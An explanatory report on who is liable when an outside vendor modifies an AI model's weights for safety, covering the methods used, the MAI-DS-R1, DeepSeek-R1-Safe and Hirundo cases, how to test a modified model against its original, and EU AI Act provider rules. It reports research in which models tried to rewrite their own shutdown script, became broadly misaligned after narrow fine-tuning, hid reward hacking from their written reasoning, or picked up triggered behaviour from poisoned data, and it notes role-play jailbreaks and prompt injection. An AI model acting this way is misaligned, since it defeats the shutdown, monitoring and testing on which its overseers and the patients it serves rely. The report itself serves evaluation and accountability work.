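# Who is responsible when an outside vendor modifies an AI model's weights for safety

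## What an outside safety modification is, and who takes part

An outside safety modification is a change that one organisation makes to another organisation's AI model to make it safer. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. A model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the predictions are good. Changing the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour, and a small industry now does this for customers. Hirundo, a start-up in Tel Aviv, edits models so that they resist manipulation or show less bias. The firm said that companies in finance, healthcare and defence were already trying its method in pilot projects (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

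Suppose a model changed in this way gives a patient dangerous advice. The organisation that trained it, the firm that changed it and the hospital that offered it to patients all contributed to that advice, and each can blame the other two. Deciding who is responsible takes some engineering as well as law, because it depends largely on exactly what the firm changed and whether the fault was there before.

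### The parties, and who holds the weights

The original developer trained the model, and the vendor modifies its weights for safety. The deployer puts the modified model to use and is usually the vendor's customer. The injured person is often a user, but sometimes someone who never used the model, and is almost never a party to the agreements among the other three.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call the original developer "upstream" and anyone who modifies the model "downstream". By that definition, a safety vendor is a downstream developer, and so is someone who strips out a model's protections. Williams and colleagues worry mostly about modifiers who raise risk, but they note that modifiers can do this by accident. The gap in knowledge they describe also applies to safety vendors. The modifier may lack the access or information to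 spot the risks of its own change, and the original developer cannot predict every change that others will make.

Real supply chains can be longer. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. It has four contributors, not counting the owner of the computers: one organisation trains the language model, another fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data.

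Who holds the weights determines what each party can physically do. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The vendor downloads a copy, changes it and gives it to the deployer, who runs it on its own or rented machines. The developer has no control over the downloaded copy and may not know that the vendor exists. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model over a network, so a vendor can change the weights only if the developer gives it access to them. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE doubted that developers would be motivated to do so.

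Some companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both run a hosted service and publish weights. DeepSeek publishes mostly under the permissive MIT licence. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that under a policy of December 2026, a model needs separate approval for each channel. A hosted model usually sits behind filters that do not come with the download, so a hospital that downloads the weights usually starts with less protection. ChinaTechNews describes a test by the evaluator Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters on and 40% of the time without them. DeepSeek's own paper on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), similarly rates the model's safety as moderate by itself and "superior" only when combined with the company's risk control system.

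When the original developer does the safety work, there is no outsider to share the blame. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, was the sole author of the result when it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of a new model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Many changes by outsiders also leave the weights alone. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), rank customisation from low to high. Careful prompts, settings such as "temperature" (how random the output is) and retrieval (where the model answers from a customer's documents) are near the bottom. Fine-tuning is near the top, just below distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The scale does not separately list unlearning, fact editing or steering, which are a safety vendor's more specialised tools.

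### How the four methods work

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. To improve a model's replies to people in distress, a vendor might write several thousand messages with a good reply to each. For each message, the vendor measures how much probability the model gives to the good reply, token by token. The lower the probability, the larger the error. A standard calculation then gives the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. The vendor adjusts each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.800 with a gradient of 0.3 becomes 0.800 − 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.797. After thousands of rounds, the model's replies have changed, though few individual weights have moved far.

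In a common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes replies, people rate them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Neither variant needs much data. *RealSafe-R1* describes how researchers used 15,000 examples generated by DeepSeek's R1 to train small versions of that model to refuse harmful requests.

A vendor can also fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, which are stored in large tables called matrices. In a model with 70 billion weights, one matrix W might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the vendor freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, one for every 256 in W. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, and the model computes with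 W + BA. The vendor can ship B and A as a separate file, called an adapter, which the deployer can remove to get the original model back. The vendor can also save W + BA as the new weights and discard the adapter. The deployer then receives a single file that doesn't separate the vendor's changes from the original weights.

Unlearning, in the strict sense, would leave a model as if certain text had never been in its training data. Retraining from scratch without that text would achieve this, at roughly the full cost of the original training. Vendors sell a shortcut, which Hirundo, in a presentation at the World Intellectual Property Organization, described as "undoing" the impact of data without retraining. The vendor gathers a forget set (say, papers on making a virus spread more easily) and a retain set (ordinary biology, medicine, general prose). It then trains the model to do badly on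 the forget set and well on the retain set, for instance by minimising

(error on the retain set) − λ × (error on the forget set),

where λ is a number that sets how hard to push. If the model gave the correct next token in a hazardous passage a probability of 0.60, its error there, the negative logarithm, was 0.51. Push the probability down to 0.05 and the error rises to 3.00. In the retain set, a token that had a probability of 0.70 should stay near 0.70. Other versions scramble the model's internal activity whenever the hazardous subject comes up.

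This shows only that the model no longer displays the knowledge under the conditions tested, not that the knowledge is gone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can efficiently draw harmful behaviour out of open-weight models by altering their weights or internal activity. They propose filtering out hazardous text before training begins, which only the original developer can do because a vendor receives a model that is already trained.

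Fact editing is much narrower. The vendor wants to change one association, such as the telephone number of a crisis line. Researchers often treat a matrix inside the model as a kind of lookup table: a list of numbers k standing for the subject goes in, and a list v standing for what the model associates with it comes out, so that Wk = v. To make the same subject produce a new output v\*, the editor adds a correction:

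W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

For example, a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) maps the subject k = (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the editor wants (5, 0) instead. The formula changes one entry from 2 to 5. An unrelated subject, (0, 1), still produces (0, 3). But the output for (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited subject, changes from (2, 3) to (5, 3). Practical methods refine the formula to limit such spillover but don't eliminate it.

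Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. This activity is the long list of numbers that represents the text so far at each layer. The vendor records it for two groups of prompts, such as those the model answers supportively and those it answers coldly, and subtracts one group's average from the other's to get a direction. Each time the model produces a token, software adds a multiple of that direction to the activity or removes the direction from it. For example, if the activity is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), adding twice the direction gives (5, 4) and removing it gives (0, 4). Anyone who copies the weights without the software gets the unsteered model.

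| Method | What changes | Can someone separate it from the rest of the model? | Can someone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Potentially every weight | No | Yes, with a saved original; later training can also wear it away |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | An added file; the original weights stay the same | Yes, until someone merges the two | Yes, by removing the file |
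| Unlearning | Many weights, or those of a few layers | No, unless the vendor trained it as an adapter | Yes, with a saved original; others may recover part of the knowledge by further training |
| Fact editing | One matrix or a few | Yes, if the editor kept the correction | Yes, by subtracting the correction |
| Steering | Internal activity during use | Yes, the direction and the code are separate | Yes, by switching it off |

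The boundaries between steering, editing and unlearning are less clear in commercial products. A vendor can make steering permanent by altering the weight matrices so that they no longer produce any activity along a chosen direction. Hirundo says it finds the directions in a model most prone to manipulation and removes them, and elsewhere lists "Vector & Weight Editing" among its techniques. It sells this work as unlearning. On those descriptions, it looks closer to permanent steering combined with editing, so it is more useful for a buyer to ask which weights changed than what the method is called.

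Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated the way Lego bricks can. Someone who has only the final model can't work out whether the original or the modification produced a bad answer, since different combinations of the two could have led to the same behaviour. That is a serious obstacle to assigning blame, but Hacker and Holweg point out that a party that keeps a copy of the base model can give both versions the same prompt and see whether the problem was there before. With an open-weight model, keeping a copy takes little more than disk space. Some faults will still come from the combination, and comparing the versions won't neatly divide those between the original and the modification.

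### Three documented cases

Microsoft released *MAI-DS-R1* in April 2025. It is DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights, further trained on about 110,000 safety examples from a public collection and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed on topics with reported biases. Microsoft wanted the model to answer questions that R1 had blocked, especially where the restrictions matched the Chinese Communist Party's line, and to produce harmful content less often. Judging by these counts, about three-quarters of the examples served the first aim.

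Microsoft tested the modified model on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. It reports that the model reasoned about as well as R1 and produced less harmful content than R1 or R1-1776, a rival modification by the company Perplexity. Microsoft also writes in the model card, the page that describes a published model, that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples". This is almost certainly a mistake for "unblocked", because the metric on the same page counts the prompts that the model newly answers.

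Microsoft added its own prefix to the model's name. In a later data summary, Microsoft (2025) names itself as the model developer but describes only the examples it added, not the data DeepSeek had trained on. Although it presents itself as the developer, Microsoft warns on the model card that the original's limitations "remain, including security considerations", and it puts medical advice out of scope.

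The second case also modifies R1, but in the opposite political direction. Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework") sets out four steps: build a safe and compliant data set, train on it under safety constraints, apply reinforcement learning, then evaluate both safety and general performance. The data are in Chinese and English, follow Chinese and foreign laws and "core values", and include both safe replies and reasoning about why a request is unsafe. The partners published the weights and kept DeepSeek's name in the title. DeepSeek had no apparent involvement, according to Baptista, who covered the release for Reuters in September 2025.

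Huawei reported a success rate of nearly 100% against common harms, a category in which it included politically sensitive content alongside toxic speech and incitement to crime. Baptista reported that the rate fell to 40% when users disguised the request through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei put the overall defence rate at 83% and the loss of general performance at under 1%. All of these figures are the company's own.

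Commercial vendors define safety differently again. In May 2026 Hirundo announced a modified version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that Google DeepMind had released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Here safety meant resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that overrides the model's instructions. Hirundo reports that attacks succeeded 4.78% of the time, about 74% less often than on the base model, which implies a base rate of roughly 19%. It found no measurable loss on general tests. Hirundo published the model under its own account, and Google DeepMind featured it in its official showcase of Gemma models. Google DeepMind therefore knew about the modification, whereas DeepSeek apparently did not know about Huawei's, but featuring a model may not amount to vouching for it.

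A contract to make a model "safer" commits the vendor to very little until someone lists the behaviours to change. Microsoft and Huawei trained the same model to respond in opposite ways to a question about Chinese politics, and the change Hirundo aimed for would not help a suicidal patient. None of the three companies made its changes to a particular customer's order. The public record of hired work is thin, mostly vendors' mentions of pilots, so an analysis of who is responsible has to start from a hypothetical case.

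### The worked example

A hospital group with sites in the European Union and the United States wants a chat assistant for patients and staff. It chooses an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, which the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The group worries that the model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous and that it responds poorly to suicidal patients. It hires a vendor to remove the hazardous biology knowledge and improve those responses.

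The vendor downloads the model and trains it on 50 million tokens, one for every 300,000 that the original developer used. EU guidance on who becomes a new provider is based on computation, and the token count is only a starting point for estimating that. The vendor does the unlearning directly in the weights, but for the suicide-related answers it trains an adapter, which it delivers as a separate file. The hospital group can therefore switch off the adapter, but it can undo the unlearning only by going back to the original model. The hospital group runs everything on its own servers. The parties have not settled whose name the modified model will carry, which may matter a good deal under EU law.

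Removing the dangerous biology from the model makes that material hard to get through the hospital's own assistant. This is useful to the hospital, but it doesn't prevent misuse elsewhere, because anyone can still download the unmodified model from the internet.

Three kinds of fault can follow. An inherited fault is one that the vendor was supposed to remove from the original model but did not, such as the assistant still missing a veiled mention of suicide. An introduced fault comes from the modification itself. For example, the unlearning might damage related knowledge, so that the assistant gives a nurse wrong advice about isolating an infectious patient. Hacker and Holweg give an example close to the vendor's other task, a model that gives harmful or suicidal advice because its human-feedback training left out critical psychological warning signs. That fault could be inherited or introduced,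 depending on how the original model would have replied. A returning fault is one that the vendor removed but that came back after a later change. In the hospital example, some of the hazardous biology reappears after the hospital's own staff fine-tune the model on discharge letters a few months after delivery. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar warning about its own model, that further fine-tuning could compromise the built-in protections.

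In the variant, the model is closed. The original developer keeps the weights, the vendor works through whatever access the developer grants, and the hospital group uses the modified model over a network. Here the developer knows about the change and could have refused it. It can also update or withdraw the model later. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an upstream update may break what others have built on a model, and that they may be unable to reverse the update. A downloaded model changes only if someone who holds the file changes it.

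### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a patient tells the assistant that she plans to end her life, the reply misses the danger, and she is badly hurt. Asking who is responsible raises several separate questions. Hacker and Holweg distinguish the duties that a regulator enforces from liability for harm. Liability needs to be divided further, because the claims rest on different grounds and different people can bring them.

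Duties to a regulator apply whether or not anyone is harmed. The EU AI Act, for example, requires certain organisations to document a model, and in some cases to evaluate it and report incidents. An authority enforces these duties, and a company can breach them on the day it releases the model. A breach does not by itself entitle the patient to compensation, although she may be able to use it as evidence.

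Strict product liability lets an injured person bring a claim against the maker of a defective product, and in some cases against others who supplied it. It is "strict" because the person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. For a modified model, the hard part is deciding which organisation counts as the maker and which product it made.

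To prove negligence, the patient must show that an organisation owed her a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable organisation would have, and so caused the harm. All three organisations could be negligent in the same case: the developer for not disclosing a known weakness, the vendor for testing only polite, direct messages, and the hospital for running the assistant overnight with no human on call. Hacker and Holweg argue that the original developer should generally not be responsible for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. By that standard, a hospital that used MAI-DS-R1 for health advice would have a weak case against Microsoft, which had ruled out that use in writing.

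Under their contract, the hospital group can claim against the vendor if the work falls short of the agreed result. The contract can also say which company ultimately pays if a patient sues, but it generally cannot take away the patient's claims, because she did not sign it. Nor can it generally transfer duties a regulator imposes to someone else. With an open-weight model, the original developer may have no negotiated contract with the others, only a public licence, and the MIT and Apache licences both disclaim warranties.

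One incident can raise all four questions, and the answers can differ. The vendor might owe the regulator nothing, owe the patient damages as a manufacturer, and recover half of those damages from the hospital group under their contract.

### The order of the work

The hospital group should begin with a written description of the change that identifies the model and version, the weights or added files involved, the method, the data, and the behaviours that should differ afterwards. Somebody also has to store an untouched copy of the original at this stage, because any later argument over whether a fault was inherited or introduced depends on that copy. The next step is to test the original and modified models with the same prompts.

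The group uses those results in its legal analysis. It first determines who is the provider of the modified model under the EU AI Act, and then who is responsible for the hospital system built on it. Next it considers product liability in the EU, liability in the United States, and whether a modification meant to reduce risk should be treated more leniently. If the model is closed, the parties must also agree on what access the developer will give.

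The full contract comes last, because its terms should follow from all of this. In practice no vendor starts work without a written agreement, so the parties will need a short preliminary one to cover the description and the first tests. It can leave liability to the full contract, but it should specify who keeps the original copy and who may see the test results.

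## Testing the modified model against the original

Most of the legal questions about a modified model depend on whether the modification raised a risk and whose work produced the fault. Comparing the modified model with the original gives evidence on both, so it comes before the legal analysis. The size of the change is a poor substitute for this comparison. Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as substantial under the EU AI Act if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, and they call it "technically incorrect" to assume that fine-tuning on a small data set can't do that. The hospital group's vendor trained on a tiny amount of text compared with the original developer, but that is almost no evidence of how the assistant now responds to a suicidal patient.

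### Three faults and three versions

The hospital group needs the original model, the version the vendor delivered, and the version in use when something went wrong. It needs all three to tell whether a fault was inherited from the original, introduced by the vendor, or fixed but later returned.

| Fault | Original | As delivered | In use at the incident | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
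| Inherited | Present | Present | Present | The assistant misses a veiled mention of suicide |
| Introduced | Absent | Present | Present | After the unlearning, it gives a nurse wrong advice about isolating an infectious patient |
| Returning | Present | Absent | Present | Hazardous biology reappears after staff fine-tune the model on discharge letters |
| The deployer's own | Absent | Absent | Present | After the same fine-tuning, it puts one patient's details in another's letter |

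In practice these entries are rates. A vendor might cut missed mentions of suicide from 3% to 1%, which is a partial success, and someone must have decided beforehand whether 1% is good enough. The written description of the change also matters, because a weakness nobody asked the vendor to fix will produce the same test results as an inherited fault, even though the vendor has not failed at anything it agreed to do.

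### Setting up the comparison

The hospital group needs an exact copy of the original model, so it keeps the weight files and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. It also records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one number in the file is altered. In a dispute two years later, either side can recompute the hashes and confirm that these are the files the vendor started from. The group does the same for the delivered version. Because the suicide-related work came as a removable adapter, the group can also test the model with the adapter switched off to learn which of the vendor's two jobs caused a problem.

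Each version then answers the same prompts with the same temperature, filters and system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts before every conversation). Otherwise a difference in the answers might come from the settings. Models usually respond with some randomness, so a single reply is weak evidence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, sampled 100 replies to each of their test questions.

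Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and whoever customises it test the result in the context where people will use it. To decide what to test, Hacker and Holweg borrow failure mode and effects analysis from engineering, in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks each by severity, likely frequency and how hard it would be to detect. A missed suicide risk ranks high because the harm is grave and the failure is hard to spot in a warm, fluent reply.

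The group should set the prompts, grading instructions and pass marks before anyone sees a result. It should also withhold some prompts from the vendor, which might otherwise train the model on them. For every reply, the group should record the model version, the settings, the full text, the grade and the grader's name.

### Effects outside the target behaviour

A vendor will naturally test the behaviour it changed, but this isn't enough. In the best-known evidence, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. Dubiński and colleagues list dangerous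 medical advice among the results. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

No safety vendor would train a hospital's model on insecure code, but a vendor's examples can have flaws that nobody notices. For example, a few hundred replies might soothe a distressed patient without asking whether she is in danger. It is an open question whether such a mild flaw would spread in the same way, and testing for it costs little.

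The test has to measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares original and fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using thirteen training sets and matched harmless controls, and scores eight misbehaviours separately. Two models with the same overall rate misbehaved in different ways. For a hospital, a model that lies about facts and a model that insults people are very different problems, even if each does so 5% of the time.

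Steering can also have wide effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that carries the broad misbehaviour. When the researchers added these directions to the model without fine-tuning it, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the steering, up to 45.4%. They chose the directions for their link to misbehaviour, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a vendor's steering. But a direction made by subtracting cold replies from supportive ones may carry more than warmth. If the supportive replies also tended to comply with any request, adding the direction could weaken the model's refusals. Tests of a steered model should include requests it ought to refuse, at every strength the deployer can set.

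Unlearning is most likely to damage knowledge close to what the vendor removed. The training protects only what the retain set covers, and the loss may barely change a general score. Suppose a medical test has 2,000 questions, 40 of them on infection control, and accuracy on those 40 falls from 90% to 60%. The overall score drops by only 0.6 percentage points, and a vendor could fairly call this no meaningful change. The group needs a separate test on infection control. It also needs one on harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, because a model that refuses to discuss overdoses with a pharmacist has also become less safe. Removed knowledge can return, so the group should repeat the hazardous-biology test after every later change to the weights, preferably through a specialist evaluator.

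### Faults that appear only in certain settings

A fix may hide a fault without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies. This is close to what a safety vendor does when it trains a model with a known fault on good answers. The repaired models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. A buyer who ran only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that the inherited fault was gone.

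The researchers measured the size of this gap in a related experiment that mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in one training set. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.1% for its GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for each answer as a piece of Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training set.

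Another training set consisted of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The modified model scored as well as the original on a general test of truthfulness.

In the hospital, the cue might be the layout of a discharge letter or a template from the records system. The group should therefore test with its own system prompt, templates and languages, and with real messages with patients' identities removed. In a similar test, Google DeepMind ran automatic graders over model responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. It warned that many of the flagged answers were probably false alarms, so a clinician would have to read the hospital's flagged replies, ideally without knowing which model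 produced them.

A change in context can also make it harder to classify a fault in the table. If the hospital changes its template a year after delivery and the assistant starts to miss suicidal messages, the fault seems to have returned. The group can check by running the delivered version with the new template. If that version also fails, the vendor never removed the fault, and the new template exposed it.

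A vendor might offer to show its training data instead of taking these tests. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to accept the data as a substitute. The researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

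Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name), so training attaches the German habit to the task. The clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. In their simplified model, the strength of the habit when the trigger appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With n = 5,000 and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.

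Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. Their bad examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model won't show it elsewhere. After training only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of a training set of the same size was clean, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. The researchers built their own poisoned data and, apart from a small image classifier, tested only two small language models. But the principle that a data set can be harmless alone and harmful in combination applies directly to a vendor and a hospital that pool their examples in one training run, because each could truthfully show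 that its own data had no effect by itself. The researchers did not test adding the clean data in a later, separate run, as would happen if the hospital trained the model on its discharge letters after delivery.

### Grading what the model does

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can become cleaner without the model becoming safer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised written reasoning that showed hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose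 from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from a penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from the original. With the penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem honestly. The penalty reduced broad misbehaviour but made the reasoning less trustworthy. For the hospital, this means grading whether the assistant asked the patient about immediate danger and alerted a nurse, and giving no credit for a note in its reasoning that it had considered the risk.

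### What the numbers can establish

Suppose the hospital group draws two independent sets of 4,000 prompts from the same pool of realistic messages. The original gives 12 harmful answers to its set (0.3%) and the modified model gives 31 to the other (0.775%). If both models had the same underlying rate, the best estimate of it would be 43 in 8,000, or 0.5375%. The standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, would be

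√(0.005375 × 0.994625 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.00163.

The observed difference is 0.00475, or about 2.9 standard errors. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.5 to 8 extra harmful answers per 1,000 prompts. This is good evidence that the modification made the model less safe, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

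The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 4,000 prompts are really 400 situations with ten wordings each, and answers to different wordings of the same situation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times larger. Then z falls to about 1.7 and p rises to about 0.08, which most statisticians would call inconclusive. The number of comparisons also matters. A group that tests 20 behaviours at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result above would not meet it. Harmful answers may still have doubled, so the sensible response is to test that behaviour again on fresh prompts rather than dismiss the result.

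Giving both models the same 4,000 prompts is usually better, but it requires a different calculation. If both models fail on 10 prompts, the original alone fails on 2 and the modified model alone fails on 21, the totals are still 12 and 31. Only the 23 prompts where the models differ provide information about the change, and a split of 21 to 2 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Unlike the totals, the paired results also show that the modification fixed 2 failures and added 21.

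None of this proves what caused a particular patient's injury. At the rates above, about 12 of the modified model's 31 harmful answers would have been expected without the modification, and the other 19, or 61%, are excess. For a particular incident, the group should run the actual conversation several hundred times on each version.

If the modified model gives no harmful answers in 4,000 independent prompts, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of harmful answers above about one in 1,300. At a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 0.00075. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit. The result is also strong evidence of improvement over an original that failed 12 times.

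Passing a 4,000-prompt test does not rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, since a model that failed that often would still pass 67% of the time. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the assistant handles 200,000 such conversations a year, a rate at the test's upper limit of one in 1,300 would mean about 150 harmful answers. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on fish recipes also had a rate of zero on the standard questions.

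### From test results to responsibility

Hacker and Holweg propose using this comparison to assign liability according to what caused the harm. If the original does not produce the harmful output, "at least not with statistical significance", the modification must be the cause and only the modifier is liable. If the original does produce it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable. Where both contributed, for example because the modifier worsened an existing risk, they may be jointly and severally liable, meaning the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Joint and several liability would be likely for the model that went from 12 harmful answers to 31.

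The rule works well for faults that the modification introduces. If the original gives correct advice about isolating patients in 1,000 trials and the modified model gives wrong advice in 60, the original developer can clear itself without knowing anything about the vendor's methods. The vendor also can't blame the errors on the general unreliability of language models.

Hacker and Holweg do not define "statistical significance" precisely enough. A single confirmed harmful answer proves that the original's rate is above zero, so significance presumably means a rate above some acceptable level, which they do not specify. The number of prompts also affects the outcome. With 400 prompts per model, the rates in the example would yield about one harmful answer from the original and three from the modified model, too few to prove much about either. A party that wants to find no difference can run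 a small test, so the parties need to agree on the sample size as well as the threshold.

Faults inherited from the original model are a larger problem. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance. If the original model already discriminated, they hold its developer ultimately responsible, and the modifier and deployer can recover from the developer whatever they had to pay. That is reasonable when the modifier was adapting the model for insurance and had no reason to suspect the bias. But the hospital's vendor was paid to fix how the model responds to suicidal patients. The less the vendor improves the model, the more closely its failures match the original's and the stronger the vendor's defence. If the original misses 120 of 4,000 veiled messages and the modified model misses 118, the original developer would be held responsible and the vendor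 would not, even though the vendor fixed almost nothing.

Testing the modified model against the original shows whether the modification made things worse, but not whether the vendor did its job. Hacker and Holweg's wider account of negligence partly fills this gap. They argue that each party must do what is possible, reasonable and appropriate given its control over the system, and a vendor hired to remove a fault had both the control and the task. The modified model should therefore also be tested against the result the vendor promised.

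Comparing only the original model with the version in use can also mislead when a removed fault returns. The vendor removed the hazardous biology knowledge, but the hospital staff's fine-tuning brought it back. Because the original and the version in use both have the knowledge, the rule, read literally, would hold the original developer liable. Only testing the version the vendor delivered would show that the knowledge was gone before the hospital's fine-tuning.

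Some cases are harder because the fault introduced by the modifier depends on a weakness already in the original model. Zhang and colleagues used the internal activity of unmodified models to predict how well they would score after narrow fine-tuning. A developer might therefore have shipped a model that passes every test but is unusually easy to damage. The rule places the whole loss on the modifier, which is probably the right default because the modifier made the last change and could have tested it. The rule is less convincing if the developer knew of the weakness and did not disclose it, which would fall under Hacker and Holweg's exception for inadequate warnings.

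### When nobody can run the original

Comparing the two models requires a working copy of the original. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified reference versions of their models. They consider this technically feasible because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes and developers would not have to upload their training data. The hospital's 70-billion-weight model would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A companion registry would record the main features of modified models. The EU's existing database covers only high-risk AI systems and holds descriptions of them, not the models themselves.

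A voluntary scheme gives the developer of a closed model little reason to hand over its weights, which are its most valuable asset. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose that if no reference version exists, a court should presume that the original was at fault until its developer shows otherwise, which they acknowledge would require new legislation. The developer could still keep its weights secret by providing verifiable documents or by showing its evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The third-party option seems the most realistic for closed models because it exposes the least. The weights alone would not fully reproduce a hosted service anyway, because its filters and system prompt also shape the answers.

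If the model is open-weight, the hospital group can keep its own copy of the original. In the closed variant of the example, the group depends on the developer to keep the original available. Suppose the developer retires it in March, and in June a patient sues over a reply she received in February. Nobody outside the developer could then run her conversation on the original, and perhaps nobody inside could either. The best remaining evidence would be the answers the group recorded from the original before the vendor started work. Those answers can show how the original handled similar messages, but not how it would have replied to hers.

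## Who is the provider of the modified model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, which in the hospital example is the original developer. Under the European Commission's interpretation, neither the vendor nor the hospital group becomes a provider of the modified model, because the vendor used only about 1/100,000 of the computation required. The Commission will probably enforce the Act this way, but it is less certain that the law supports this interpretation, since the Act's articles don't say when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The answer may also change if the model is closed or if the vendor puts its own name on the modified model.

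### What a provider is and what it must do

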